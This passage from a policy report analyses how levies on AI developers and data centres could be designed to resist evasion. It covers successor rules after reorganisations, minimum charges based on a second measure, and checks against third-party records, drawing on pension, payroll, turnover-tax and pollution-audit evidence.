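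ERISA also protects honest sales. A company that sells a business's assets normally leaves that business's shared pension plan, but under section 4204 it can avoid withdrawal liability if an unrelated buyer agrees to keep contributing at about the same level and posts a bond. The buyer takes over the seller's last five years of contribution history, and the seller stays liable for five years in case the buyer leaves. This meets both aims of a successor rule, because only one company carries the history and another backs its liability.

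### Britain's contribution notices

Under the Pensions Act 2004, the UK's Pensions Regulator can send a "contribution notice", which is a demand for money, to anyone connected or associated with the employer that sponsors a pension scheme, including a parent company or a director. The notice must concern something the recipient did or deliberately failed to do in the previous six years. At first the regulator had to show that one of the recipient's main purposes was to avoid the pension debt. Since 2008 it has also been enough to show that the act materially reduced the chance of members receiving their pensions. Parliament added two more tests in 2021, based on the employer's finances. The regulator must always show that the demand is reasonable.

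The regulator's first notice concerned a business that moved much as OldCo's did. Bonas, a British maker of weaving equipment, belonged to the Belgian group Michel Van de Wiele. In December 2006 Bonas went into administration, a form of insolvency, and its business passed immediately to a new company in the same group. The pension scheme stayed behind with no employer able to fund it. In 2010 the regulator's panel decided that the Belgian parent should pay about £5.1 million. The parent appealed, and a tribunal judge indicated that a notice should compensate the scheme for the loss caused, not punish the parent. The regulator settled in 2011 for £60,000.

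The regulator did better with the department store chain BHS. Its owner, Sir Philip Green, sold BHS for £1 in 2015 to a company led by Dominic Chappell, and the chain collapsed a year later with a large pension shortfall. After the regulator started proceedings, Green agreed in 2017 to pay up to £363 million. In 2018 the regulator's panel decided to issue notices requiring Chappell to pay about £9.5 million.

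The regulator has issued only a handful of notices, so its record depends heavily on a few cases. The BHS case suggests that the power matters most as a threat to a rich former owner who cares about his reputation. In the Bonas case, the parent paid about 1% of the sum first demanded. Companies planning a deal can ask the regulator for "clearance", a statement that it will not use its powers over that deal, provided they have described the facts correctly. Clearance helps companies cope with a vague test, but they need staff to prepare each application and the regulator needs staff to assess it.

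### Automatic rules and purpose tests

| Rule | What the authority must show | Can the parties predict the result? | Effect on honest deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment records, common ownership | A transfer of business between related employers | Usually | A real reorganisation carries its record along; sales to outsiders are mostly unaffected |
| PBGC counting date | The date and size of the transfer | Almost always | The total premium stays the same |
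| ERISA sections 4069 and 4212(c) | That avoiding liability was a principal purpose | Often not | A useful deal can lead to a claim years later |
| UK contribution notice | A purpose or a harmful effect, a connection, and reasonableness | Only with clearance | Connected parties may delay a deal to seek clearance |

Automatic rules are cheaper to enforce and hard to dispute, as the 775 cases suggest. But they cover only the moves that rule-makers foresaw, and PBGC had to amend its rule when advisers found others. Purpose tests can reach a new scheme without a new rule, but to win, the authority needs evidence such as emails, board papers or suspicious timing, and a company with good lawyers will word its board papers carefully.

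The simplest design is an automatic rule for common cases, backed by a purpose test for unusual ones. Congress did roughly this in 2004, when it set an automatic rule for related companies and a purpose test for acquired ones, and let the Labor Secretary write further rules.

PBGC's version would work poorly for compute. Moving the counting date by a day works for pension members because they are there on both days, but a developer uses compute over a whole year, so a count on 1 January could only cover past use. The unemployment insurance rule is a better model for a levy on yearly compute because it transfers the past record. If OldCo and NewCo have the same owner, NewCo takes over the 150 units and OldCo's record falls to zero. The training logs would show which runs belonged to the team that moved.

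### Changes of ownership under the RAISE Act

New York has no general successor rule for its assessment on large frontier developers, but some of its rules would cover a move like OldCo's better than the invented levy does. Because the Act covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, OldCo would remain a frontier developer after it stopped training. NewCo would become one when it started a training run intended to exceed 10^26 operations. Both would count as large if the group's revenue was above $500 million.

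This avoids a gap but could count the same work twice. If New York charged equal shares, a group that moved its training to a new subsidiary might owe two shares, like the group with two developers in the previous section. Shares based on each developer's own compute would avoid this, as long as each run was reported under only one developer.

A developer must renew its disclosure statement when ownership of a frontier model passes to someone else. If the company's shares are sold, the company still owns the model, but the reported list of owners may change enough to require a renewal too. Under the bill text on the New York State Senate website, a privately held developer must also disclose past owners of its "predecessors". That would help the office trace a business that had moved between companies, though the Act doesn't define "predecessors".

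The Act leaves several questions to the office, whose rulemaking power Davis Wright Tremaine describes as broad:

- Whether the seller or the buyer must renew the statement, and by when. The Act gives no grace period, so a large developer that bought a model and ran it in New York the next morning might already need a new statement.
- Who pays the share for the year of the sale, and whether a buyer takes on the seller's unpaid shares or penalties.
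- Whose revenue counts when a company changes hands. The $500 million test looks at the preceding calendar year, but doesn't say on what date the companies must be affiliates.

The most important question is whether the office counts a laboratory's affiliates from the previous year or the current one. Suppose a technology group with revenue of $50 billion sells its AI laboratory to outside investors on 31 December 2026. The laboratory has trained a frontier model and had sales of $200 million. It is a large developer in 2027 if the office counts its 2026 affiliates, but not if the office counts its 2027 affiliates. Now suppose the same group buys a different laboratory, with sales of $300 million, in January 2027. That laboratory was independent until then, so it becomes a large developer at once if current affiliates count, but not until 2028 if the previous year's do. Until the office chooses,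 each laboratory can defend whichever reading exempts it. The British apprenticeship levy avoids this problem by using a single date, the start of the tax year.

Ordinary company law fills part of the gap. When two companies merge, the surviving company takes on the debts of both, so an unpaid assessment would normally pass to it. A buyer of assets usually doesn't take on the seller's debts unless it agreed to, the deal was in effect a merger, the buyer merely continues the seller's business, or the sale was fraudulent. These exceptions vary by state, and the office would have to prove one of them in court.

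### xAI and SpaceX

Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired his AI company xAI as a subsidiary in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026), paying in shares. In May, Musk confirmed that xAI would no longer be a separate company, and its products moved to the SpaceXAI brand, according to the news report *Following the merger*. SpaceX went public in June.

The merger probably changed little about who counts as a large frontier developer. xAI had probably already passed New York's compute threshold with Grok 4. Musk very likely controlled both companies before the merger, so SpaceX's revenue would have counted towards xAI's $500 million test anyway.

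The merger could change how much the company pays. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes xAI's revenue as scant beside SpaceX's, with much of it coming from Musk's other businesses. Suppose New York divides its $10.4 million cost among developers in proportion to their revenue, and four other developers have combined revenue of $100 billion. A separate AI company with revenue of $1 billion would owe about $103,000. If it became a division of a company with revenue of $20 billion, mostly from rockets and satellites, the bill would be about $1.73 million, even though it used the same compute and created the same work for the regulator. The group would therefore have a reason to keep its AI business in a separate subsidiary, which is another argument for dividing the cost in proportion to compute.

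The legal form of a reorganisation also affects which company counts as having trained a model. If SpaceX merged xAI into another company, the combined company would have xAI's history, including the models it trained. If SpaceX instead moved the staff and models out and kept xAI as a shell, the shell would still be the one that "has trained" them. The office can ask which happened, because it sets the contents of the disclosure form. The Act's own list of owners would help less now that SpaceX is public, because the shorter list for publicly traded groups probably leaves out predecessors' past owners.

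### Licensing the technology and hiring the staff

Some large AI companies have acquired most of a smaller rival's business without buying the company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two founders of the startup Inflection AI, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its staff. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to Inflection's models. Inflection carried on under a new chief executive and turned to selling AI services to businesses.

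Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) treated Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger. It decided in September 2024 that the team, its know-how and the licence together amounted to a business that Microsoft had taken over. The CMA then cleared the deal because Inflection was not a strong enough competitor for its loss to matter. Germany's competition authority also regarded the deal as a merger, but said it lacked jurisdiction because Inflection did too little business in Germany.

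None of the older levy rules would clearly have covered this. Under the 2004 unemployment law, a record moves automatically only between related employers, and Microsoft and Inflection were separate companies. A levy for 2027 based on 2026 compute, like the one at the start of this section, would have the same gap. If a startup used 30 units in 2026 and a larger company licensed its models and hired its researchers that December, the startup would no longer be training in January. The larger company's record wouldn't include the 30 units, and $12 million would go unpaid.

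A levy authority could borrow the CMA's approach and ask whether the hiring company took over a working business. That test is flexible but slow, and the CMA took nearly six months from the deal to reach its answer. A levy with many payers would need a more mechanical test. For example, the record could pass automatically if one company hires more than half of another's technical staff within a year and also gets a licence to its models. Either condition alone would catch too much, because researchers often change employers in groups and many companies license models without taking over anyone's business.

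A company's past compute use shouldn't follow its researchers to new employers. A rule that slightly raised a company's levy for each person it hired from a rival would tax job changes and make it harder for a struggling startup to place its staff. It would be fairer to make the startup pay the levy on its own last year of compute. Inflection received enough money in its deal to do so, and if the levy had arisen when the compute was used, Inflection would have owed it without any successor rule.

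The Inflection deal would not have cost New York anything. Inflection said it trained Inflection-2 with about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state's threshold. If a similar startup had trained a frontier model, it would remain a frontier developer after losing its staff, but its revenue would probably be too low to owe a share. The larger company would very likely already owe one because of its own models. Under a cost-sharing levy based on compute, however, the startup's last year of training would be missing from the total, and the other developers would pay slightly more.

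### Selling a model or a cluster

A developer can also sell a finished model without selling the company. New York requires a renewed disclosure statement when this happens, but the duty covers large frontier developers, and a buyer that has never trained a frontier model isn't one. The penalty clause is wider, covering "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure. But the Act doesn't define "large frontier model", and the penalty applies only when a statement required by the section is missing. A bank that bought a frontier model and ran it for its own staff could therefore argue that it owed neither a statement nor a share of the levy.

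The seller remains a frontier developer because it trained the model. If its revenue stays above $500 million, it would still seem to owe a share of the office's costs, even if it has no models left. It is odd for the seller to pay for supervising a model that someone else now runs, and if the seller closes down, nobody pays for it. A rule treating the buyer of a frontier model as having trained it would fix this. The seller would then have to stop counting as that model's developer, so that the office didn't count the model twice.

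A company that sells a cluster (a large group of connected chips) should still report the compute it used before the sale. If OldCo used 150 units on its chips in 2026 and sold them in December, it should report all 150 units, and the buyer should report only what it uses after the sale. Under a levy on the number of chips that a company holds on a given day, PBGC's table would apply again. If the cluster was sold on 31 December, and the seller counted its chips at the end of that day but the buyer counted at the start, neither would count the cluster. The authority could prevent this by setting one counting time for all companies and asking for the chips' serial numbers.

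In a sale between unrelated companies, the parties can settle much of the rest through the price. If New York made whoever was on its list on 1 January responsible for the whole year's share, a developer that sold its training business in May would know it owed the full amount and could ask the buyer to cover seven months of it. The state would have only one company to bill. PBGC takes much the same approach when one plan merges into another mid-year. But if the company responsible might not survive the sale, the state would need a second company to be liable if the first did not pay, as ERISA requires of a seller for five years.

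## Minimum charges and second measures

Aggregation and successor rules help the authority ask the right company for a figure, but the company still supplies it. If the levy depends only on that figure, the company saves money on every unit it leaves out. Lawmakers can weaken this incentive by calculating the levy separately from two quantities and charging the larger amount.

Suppose developer A again uses 40 units of compute at $0.4 million per unit and owes $16 million. It also spends $240 million a year renting chips, and the law sets a minimum charge of 5% of that spending, or $12 million. A could cut its bill to $12 million by reporting 30 units, but reporting fewer would not cut it further. To pay less, A must also understate its chip spending, which appears in its accounts, its bank statements and the chip company's invoices. The engineers who keep the training logs could falsify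 the compute figure by themselves, but they would need the finance department, and perhaps a supplier, to falsify the spending figure.

The minimum charge doesn't stop A from saving the first $4 million. A payer that falsifies only one figure can save at most the difference between the normal levy and the minimum, so a minimum far below the normal levy mostly blocks absurdly low reports, which officials would question anyway. A minimum close to the normal levy blocks more misreporting but also overcharges some honest companies. If A paid high rents and spent $400 million on the same 40 units, its minimum would be $20 million, and it would owe $4 million more than its compute justified.

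### Tokens or revenue in H.R. 10044

PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of H.R. 10044 by a service that tracks legislation, gives the formula for companies that develop, modify or sell access to large models:

levy = the larger of 2% × (market value of tokens processed) and 3% × (payments for AI services + certain transactions with related companies)

These rates apply while US unemployment is 5% or less on the U-4 measure, which includes people who have stopped looking for work because they think there are no jobs for them. Above 5%, the rates rise, so the same understatement saves a developer more.

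A company with tokens worth $100 million and revenue of $150 million has a token amount of $2 million and a revenue amount of $4.5 million, and it owes the larger. If it halves its reported token value to $50 million, the token amount drops to $1 million, but it still owes $4.5 million. It can save money only by understating revenue, and only down to $66.7 million, because below that it owes the $2 million token amount anyway. If the bill charged the average of the two amounts instead, halving the reported token value would save the company $0.5 million.

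Representative Casar told the New York Times, in an interview that TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* reproduces, that the higher-of-two rule would stop companies from gaming the tax by rapidly changing the definition of a token. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, head of the think tank American Action Forum, shares the worry about the definition. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), he doubts that anyone can define a token precisely.

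But H.R. 10044 would tax the value of tokens rather than their number, which removes much of the problem. If a new tokeniser splits the same text into half as many tokens and the company charges twice as much for each, the value stays the same. Valuing tokens is harder when the company doesn't sell them separately, as in a monthly subscription.

The token amount exceeds the revenue amount only when the tokens are worth more than 1.5 times the revenue. That can happen to a company that gives tokens away, but not to one that sells every token at the market price. Suppose an office-software firm adds an AI assistant at no extra charge. The assistant processes tokens with a market value of $300 million, and the firm records $60 million of AI revenue. The revenue amount is $1.8 million and the token amount is $6 million. Whether the firm would owe the higher sum is uncertain, because PRIA refers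 to tokens "processed", while Rep. Greg Casar's office refers to the tokens that companies "sell".

The clause on related companies deals with low prices charged between companies in the same group. If a developer licenses its model to a foreign sister company for $1 million, when an outsider would have paid $100 million, the clause adds $30,000 to the developer's revenue amount at the contract price and $3 million at the market price. PRIA's summary doesn't specify which price applies, and the clause would achieve little if it is the contract price.

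Both measures in H.R. 10044 depend on sales and prices, so a company that keeps $50 million of sales off its books could lower both at once. In May, *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026) had suggested measuring the number of tokens and the computing power used to train and run models. Those figures come from billing systems and chip records, so a company would have to falsify two unrelated sets of data to lower both. Casar's measures would also have covered training. But the government would have had to check compute, and the change to revenue was probably sensible for raising money.

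Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for a token tax but would welcome combining it with a tax on FLOP, which may be easier to audit. They prefer tokens as the main base because a developer that halves the FLOP needed to produce 1,000 tokens would pay half as much FLOP tax, even though the tokens replace just as much human work.

Irwin and colleagues also propose a kind of minimum charge for companies that underreport tokens. If an authority can't verify the count, it would charge for the average number of tokens that a model of that type uses per request. Norway similarly taxes oil companies on official "norm" prices instead of the prices they report. Suppose a provider reports 200 tokens for each of 5 billion answers, and the average is 800. At $10 per million tokens, the taxable value rises from $10 million to $40 million. To avoid the higher charge, the provider would have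 to understate the number of answers or claim to run a cheaper model.

The method is not ready to use. Irwin and colleagues describe both norm rates and outside checks on token counts as unsolved problems. An average would also go out of date quickly, since a reasoning model may write a hundred times as much text for a hard question as for an easy one. A provider whose answers are unusually short would pay for tokens it never produced.

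### Minimum receipts for data centres

The Wyden paper uses cost as its second measure because a company that runs its AI service in its own data centre has no receipts to tax. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff therefore propose calculating "deemed minimum gross receipts" for the site. This sum would be the year's expenses, such as rent, wages and electricity, plus part of the cost of the site's buildings and equipment and a profit markup that reflects returns in the technology industry. Each year the operator would pay tax on the greater of this sum and its actual receipts. The method resembles the "cost-plus" rules that tax authorities use to price sales between companies in the same group.

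The staff do not give a markup, and say only that the rate would be in the low single digits. The illustrative example below assumes a rate of 3%, a markup of 20%, and a site that cost $10 billion, with a tenth of that cost counted each year.

| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| One-tenth of buildings and equipment | 1,000 |
| Electricity | 300 |
| Rent, wages and other yearly costs | 200 |
| Markup of 20% | 300 |
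| Deemed minimum receipts | 1,800 |

The minimum tax is $54 million. If the operator uses the whole site itself, it has no actual receipts and would owe nothing without the minimum. If it sells the computing to a developer it partly owns for $1 billion, the minimum raises its tax from $30 million to $54 million. If it sells to outsiders for $2.2 billion, it owes $66 million, so the minimum has no effect.

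The minimum would apply only to the largest companies, under the tests of $25 billion in data-centre assets and $2 billion in yearly spending described earlier. It would also cover sites that these companies control through financing. For example, a technology company might guarantee a builder's loans and choose a site's equipment and customers without owning or leasing the site.

Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson object in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that this could draw in anyone with complex financial arrangements with a data centre. The staff limit it to financing from "the largest players", so it should not cover an ordinary lender. But officials would still have to decide when a guarantee amounts to control, and a company could arrange its contracts to stay just short of that point.

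A minimum based on costs also gives companies a reason to understate their costs. If the operator in the example could spread the cost of its equipment over twenty years instead of ten, the minimum receipts would fall to $1.2 billion and the tax to $36 million, so the law should set the share of that cost that counts each year. For wages and electricity, the ordinary income tax partly offsets this incentive. A profitable company that reports an extra dollar of expenses saves 21 cents of federal income tax and, in this example, adds 3.6 cents to its minimum. It would therefore lose money by hiding real costs, whereas hiding receipts would lower both taxes.

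The minimum can overcharge a site whose sales vary. Suppose the same data centre receives $1 billion in its first year and $2.6 billion in its second. It pays the $54 million minimum and then $78 million, or $132 million in total, while 3% of its receipts over the two years is $108 million. The staff say they may consider a limited credit for operators in this position.

They also propose a discount for older assets, except for the largest companies. If a fifth of a data centre's assets, measured at original cost, date from before 2024, the tax falls by 20%. An operator could gain by keeping worn-out servers on its books, since an idle machine from 2022 would count at its full purchase price.

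### Bases read from a meter

A levy on electricity gives the payer much less room to choose the figure it reports. Virginia charges data centres 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour and limits the total to $600 million a year for two years, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers*. Representative Salinas's *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* would charge one cent per kilowatt-hour nationwide at sites with a capacity or peak load above one megawatt. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, Thomson Reuters reports. That implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours, about what American data centres used in 2023, so the tax would probably raise more now.

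A company can't easily understate the electricity it buys, because the utility has the meter readings, but power from the company's own gas turbines doesn't pass through that meter. Virginia taxes that power anyway, and the Salinas bill seems to include it by covering electricity "used by" a data centre. To measure it, the authority would have to rely on a meter at the operator's own generator.

Virginia's charge has a cap and the Salinas bill has a threshold, and either could affect reporting. Virginia's total charge stops rising once data centres use more than about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours in a year. If the state then reduced every bill in proportion, the charge would become a cost-sharing levy, and one operator's understatement would raise the others' bills. Under the Salinas bill, a site running steadily just above one megawatt would owe about $88,000 a year, and one just below it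 would owe nothing. The owner of a five-megawatt campus could save about $438,000 a year by persuading the authority that its six buildings, each below one megawatt, were separate facilities. A 100-megawatt site would need more than a hundred buildings to avoid the charge this way.

However, electricity use tracks compute only loosely, because newer chips need less electricity for the same work. At 40% utilisation, and leaving out cooling and other equipment, 10^26 operations take about 93 million kilowatt-hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, which the company rates at 400 watts, and 49 million on its faster H100s, rated at 700 watts. At one cent per kilowatt-hour, the tax is $0.93 million on the A100s or $0.49 million on the H100s. Both amounts are below 1% of the roughly $139 million it would cost to rent the chips in the earlier example, so the tax would hardly change anyone's decision to train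 a model.

The bill also depends on how much work chips do per kilowatt-hour. A chip that spends much of its time waiting for data still draws a lot of power, so electricity use follows chip-hours more closely than operations. If chips keep improving, revenue per operation will fall. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, similarly expect the base of a compute tax to shrink as training becomes more efficient.

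Electricity use might work better as the basis for a minimum charge under a compute levy. If chips use two-thirds of a site's power, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 74 million kilowatt-hours with H100s and 139 million with A100s. If the law assumed at least 10^18 operations per kilowatt-hour, the H100 user would pay for at least 0.74 × 10^26 operations, but an honest A100 user would pay for 1.39 × 10^26. Lowering the assumption to 0.72 × 10^18 would charge the A100 user correctly but let the H100 user hide 47% of its compute. Lawmakers could set a separate minimum for each type of chip, but the authority would need to know which chips each site used.

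### Pakistan's minimum tax on turnover

No AI developer has yet paid a levy with a second measure. The best evidence that a second measure can reduce misreporting comes from company taxes in Pakistan. *Production versus revenue efficiency with limited tax capacity* (Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2015) studies these taxes using administrative data.

Companies there owed 35% of their profits or 0.5% of their turnover (total sales), whichever was more. The two amounts are equal when profit is 1.43% of turnover. A company with turnover of $100 million and a true profit of $3 million should pay $1.05 million. If it invents $1.57 million of costs, it can report a profit of $1.43 million and pay $0.5 million. Inventing more costs would save nothing, because it would still owe 0.5% of its turnover. Hiding sales would lower the tax further, but concealing $10 million of them would save only $50,000.

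Companies should therefore cluster at a reported profit of 1.43%, and the returns for 2006 to 2010 contain a large cluster there. According to Microeconomic Insights' *Designing tax policy in high-evasion economies*, the cluster moved to 2.86% in 2010, after the turnover tax rate doubled, and was at 2.5% for newly incorporated companies that paid a lower profit tax. It disappeared when the government temporarily dropped the minimum tax.

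The working-paper version, *Production vs Revenue Efficiency With Limited Tax Capacity* (2014), explains why the cluster probably reflects false reports. A tax of half a per cent barely changes whether an extra sale is worth making, so few companies would change their real business enough to land on that exact profit rate. Best and colleagues also tested whether companies taxed on turnover had stopped listing all their costs, and found this was not a major factor. They estimate that, compared with a profit tax, the turnover tax reduced evasion by up to 60% to 70% of corporate income. In their model, replacing the profit tax entirely with a turnover tax raises revenue by 74% without lowering companies' total after-tax profits.

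But a turnover tax distorts production. If a spinner sells yarn to a weaver, who sells cloth to a shirtmaker, the tax applies to each sale, while a single company that did all three jobs would pay once. This gives companies a reason to merge or buy less from suppliers. The evasion estimate doesn't measure this repeated taxation or the closures that a tax on sales can cause, and the estimated gains leave out effects along the supply chain.

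A similar tax in Honduras had a clearer cost. From 2014 to 2017, companies with revenue above 10 million lempiras (about $400,000) owed 25% of profits or 1.5% of revenue, whichever was higher. *Corporate Taxation and Evasion Responses* (Lobel, Scot and Zúniga, 2022) estimates that the minimum raised tax revenue by up to 30% but cut total profits by 10%. Raising the same money with a higher profit tax would have required a 40% rate and cut profits by 20%, because companies would have wasted more on evading it.

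Companies in Honduras also understated the second measure, revenue. Some that would have been just over the 10 million threshold reported 15% to 30% less revenue to stay under it. The cluster just below the threshold was 65% larger among companies for which the tax authority had less third-party information about sales. A minimum charge on AI developers would have the same weakness if it began at a threshold and relied on a figure that only the developer could see.

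Best and colleagues favour turnover taxes mainly for countries with weak enforcement, and argue that countries with strong tax administrations should stay closer to a profit tax. The United States can audit a company's costs much better than Pakistan could, but no tax authority has much experience auditing compute. The Pakistani result is therefore better evidence for adding a second measure to a compute levy than for replacing the US profit tax with a receipts tax.

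### When the tax is larger than the profit

A tax on receipts does not depend on what a company spends. Its share of profit equals the tax rate divided by the profit margin, so a 3% tax takes 10% of the profit of a company with a 30% margin and all the profit of one with a 3% margin. Lautz and colleagues put a 4% receipts tax at 40% to 200% of net income, depending on the company's expenses.

Michel (2026) applied the point to the Wyden proposal in *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*, written for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours low taxes. He used a Tax Foundation model of a $1 billion data centre with $220 million in revenue and $33 million in profit, a 15% margin. A 3% receipts tax would cost it $6.6 million, a fifth of its profit. In Santa Clara County, California, where taxes in the model are already 80% of profit, the total would reach 100%.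 At a 10% margin, taxes would exceed profit in four of the model's twelve locations.

The arithmetic is right, but most of the burden in Santa Clara comes from existing taxes, mainly on property, equipment and electricity. Michel also chose the 3% rate himself, and he adds the full $6.6 million even though companies can usually deduct such taxes from taxable income. The deduction would reduce the federal cost to about $5.2 million and the Santa Clara total to about 96%. Operators might also pass some of the tax on to customers, since competitors with American data centres would face it too.

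The objection is stronger for companies that resell AI. Suppose a firm buys tokens from a developer, builds them into a product and earns a 2% margin on $500 million in sales. If H.R. 10044 covered the firm as a seller of AI services, the firm would owe $15 million on a profit of $10 million, and the developer might already have paid tax on the same tokens. Irwin and colleagues would exempt sales to businesses and tax only final use. That would prevent double taxation but give providers a reason to record consumers as businesses.

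Casar defends taxing AI use directly because employers may dismiss workers before AI companies make a profit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested such a tax, a 3% federal levy on revenue from model use, and called it a reasonable solution, according to Osmonbekov. Michel would rather wait and tax profits, since a receipts tax charges companies before anyone knows whether their investments will succeed.

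The rate matters more than this disagreement for limiting misreporting. Pakistan's 0.5% minimum would take a sixth of the profit of a company with a 3% margin. A minimum at that level would rarely ruin an honest company, though it would stop fewer understatements than a 3% minimum. Exempting companies with low margins would be a worse compromise, because a company could invent costs, as the Pakistani companies did, to qualify.

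## Checking reports against other people's records

A minimum charge forces a dishonest developer to falsify two figures, but the developer still supplies both. A third-party report, which is information about a payer that someone else sends to the authority, is a stronger check. If a cloud company reports that developer A rented 108 million chip-hours and A declares 80 million, a computer will flag the gap without an official having to visit A. In the earlier model of evasion, the chance of detection jumps to nearly 100% for any declared figure below the reported one.

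The check fails if nobody else has a record, or if the person who keeps it gains from the same lie, as when a worker agrees to take part of a wage in cash. It also fails when the payer corrects a line that others report but adds a false entry on one that they don't. Economists have studied these failures in income tax, payroll tax and pollution control. No comparable study of AI developers exists.

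### Income that employers and banks report

The best-known evidence comes from Danish income tax. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) covers a representative sample of more than 40,000 tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and left the other half unaudited. Auditors found that people had hidden only about 0.3% of the income that employers, banks and others had already reported, but around 40% of the income that only they reported. Overall evasion was low because third parties report about 95% of all income in Denmark.

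The next year the authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. The letters and the earlier audits made people declare more of the income that nobody else reported. They had little effect on income that others did report, where there was almost nothing to correct.

The authority didn't randomise which income had a third-party report, so some of the gap may reflect the kind of people who earn each type. But a gap between 0.3% and 40% is too large for that alone to explain. Audits also miss some hidden income, so the share of self-employment earnings that goes unreported is probably higher than the audits found.

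### False entries on another line

Ecuador is an example of a country whose tax authority has third-party reports for only part of a return. Companies must list their purchases from each supplier to claim deductions for value-added tax, so every buyer also reports the seller's revenue. In 2011 and 2012 the tax authority combined these lists with card, customs and bank data, and sent almost 8,000 notices to companies that had declared less revenue than others had reported for them. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studied the replies.

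Only 10% to 20% of companies filed an amended return after the notice, partly because legal limits made it hard for the authority to prosecute those that didn't. The companies that did amend raised their reported revenue by 93 cents for each dollar of the gap when the notice gave the amount, and 36% of them matched the authority's figure exactly. They also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for each extra dollar of revenue, most often under "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard to verify.

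The sample notice in the article lists a company's declared revenue as $190,500 and the authority's figure as $255,300. If the company responded as the average company did, it would add about $60,300 of revenue and $57,900 of costs. This would raise its taxable profit by $2,400 and its tax, at Ecuador's rates, by about $500. If the whole gap had been hidden profit, it would have owed about $13,800 more.

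Because the notices concerned past years, the companies could change only what they reported. Honest mistakes don't explain the pattern well. More than a quarter of the notified companies had first declared no revenue at all. In the first round, when the authority told companies only that a gap existed, they admitted 36 cents per dollar of it. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that the companies were misreporting before and after the notices. An authority that leaves its own figure out of the first letter therefore learns something about who is lying, though it collects less from that letter.

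A compute levy would have the same weakness if it covered only training. Suppose a cloud company reports enough chip-hours to account for all 40 of A's units. A could accept the total but falsely declare that 10 units were used to answer customers' requests, which the levy leaves out. A would save the same $4 million as if it had reported only 30 units and nobody had checked, and the cloud company's invoices couldn't be used to disprove its claim.

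To close this gap, the authority needs either a levy on all chip-hours or an outside record for the excluded line. Billing records would help with the second, because a provider that charges by the token can show how many it sold. If A's sales accounted for only 3 units, A would have to explain the other 7. Free services and a company's own use of its models would remain hard to check.

### Workers who gain from a true figure

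Mexico's reform focused on workers, who could contradict their employers' reports. Employers there report each worker's wage to the social security agency and pay contributions of 18% to 23% of it. *Enlisting Employees in Improving Payroll-Tax Compliance* (Kumler, Verhoogen and Frías, 2023) compared those reports with a household survey that asked workers about their take-home pay. The researchers couldn't match individuals, so they compared groups of men of similar age in the same cities and industries, at employers of similar size.

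Small employers understated wages the most. In 1990, employers with up to ten workers reported median wages that were, on average, less than half of what the survey showed, while those with more than 250 reported about 84%. One likely reason is that a false payroll is harder to keep secret in a large company, where more people see it and any of them can reveal it.

Workers had little reason to complain, because more than 80% of retirees received the minimum pension whatever wage their employer had declared. From July 1997, a new system paid contributions into a personal account for each worker and sent out statements three times a year. The accounts mattered most to young workers. In the paper's simulation, a man of 30 earning 200 pesos a day would get a pension worth about 1.04 million pesos from his account, against 0.60 million under the old rules. For a man of 50 on the same wage, the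 old pension was worth more, and he could legally keep it.

Before the reform, the gap between surveyed and reported wages had moved in much the same way for younger and older men. By 2000 to 2003, the gap in median wages had narrowed by roughly 6% to 8% more for men aged 45 or under than for older men. There was no clear effect on this measure in the first two years, and most of the underreporting remained. The reform gave workers better information and a stronger motive at the same time, so Kumler and colleagues can't say which of the two narrowed the gap. They also don't know whether workers had earlier colluded with employers or hadn't known about the underreporting.

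A levy on headcount could copy this directly. If a data labeller's pension or sick pay depended on the company counting her, she would have a reason to check that it had. Nobody has that kind of personal interest in a developer's compute figure, so a law would have to create one, for instance by paying people who expose false figures.

### Auditors the payer chooses

An authority with no outside records to check a report against can require the payer to hire an auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat did this in 1996 for industrial plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hired and paid a certified firm to measure its emissions three times a year. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years running and could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports. Even so, plant operators said they could buy a report for about $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements.

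Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform with the state's pollution regulator. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have such an audit and randomly put half of them under new rules. Under these rules:

- The regulator assigned each plant its auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements.
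- An independent agency measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on accuracy.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits, and many of these false readings were just below it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully for the plants under the new ones, so the change came from the rules rather than from better auditors. Plants under the new rules then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

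Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the trial can't show which of them mattered. A regulator with little money therefore can't use it to decide whether to skip the repeat measurements, but experience in China's carbon market suggests that they are necessary.

The national market opened in July 2021 and at first covered a little over 2,000 power companies. Each company's emissions depended on the carbon content of its coal. A plant that didn't test its coal had to use a default value well above what most coal contains, so a low test result was worth money. Provincial governments could commission and pay the verifiers who reviewed the reports, an arrangement similar to the Gujarat reform. But plants hired the consultants who helped prepare the reports and the laboratories that tested the coal.

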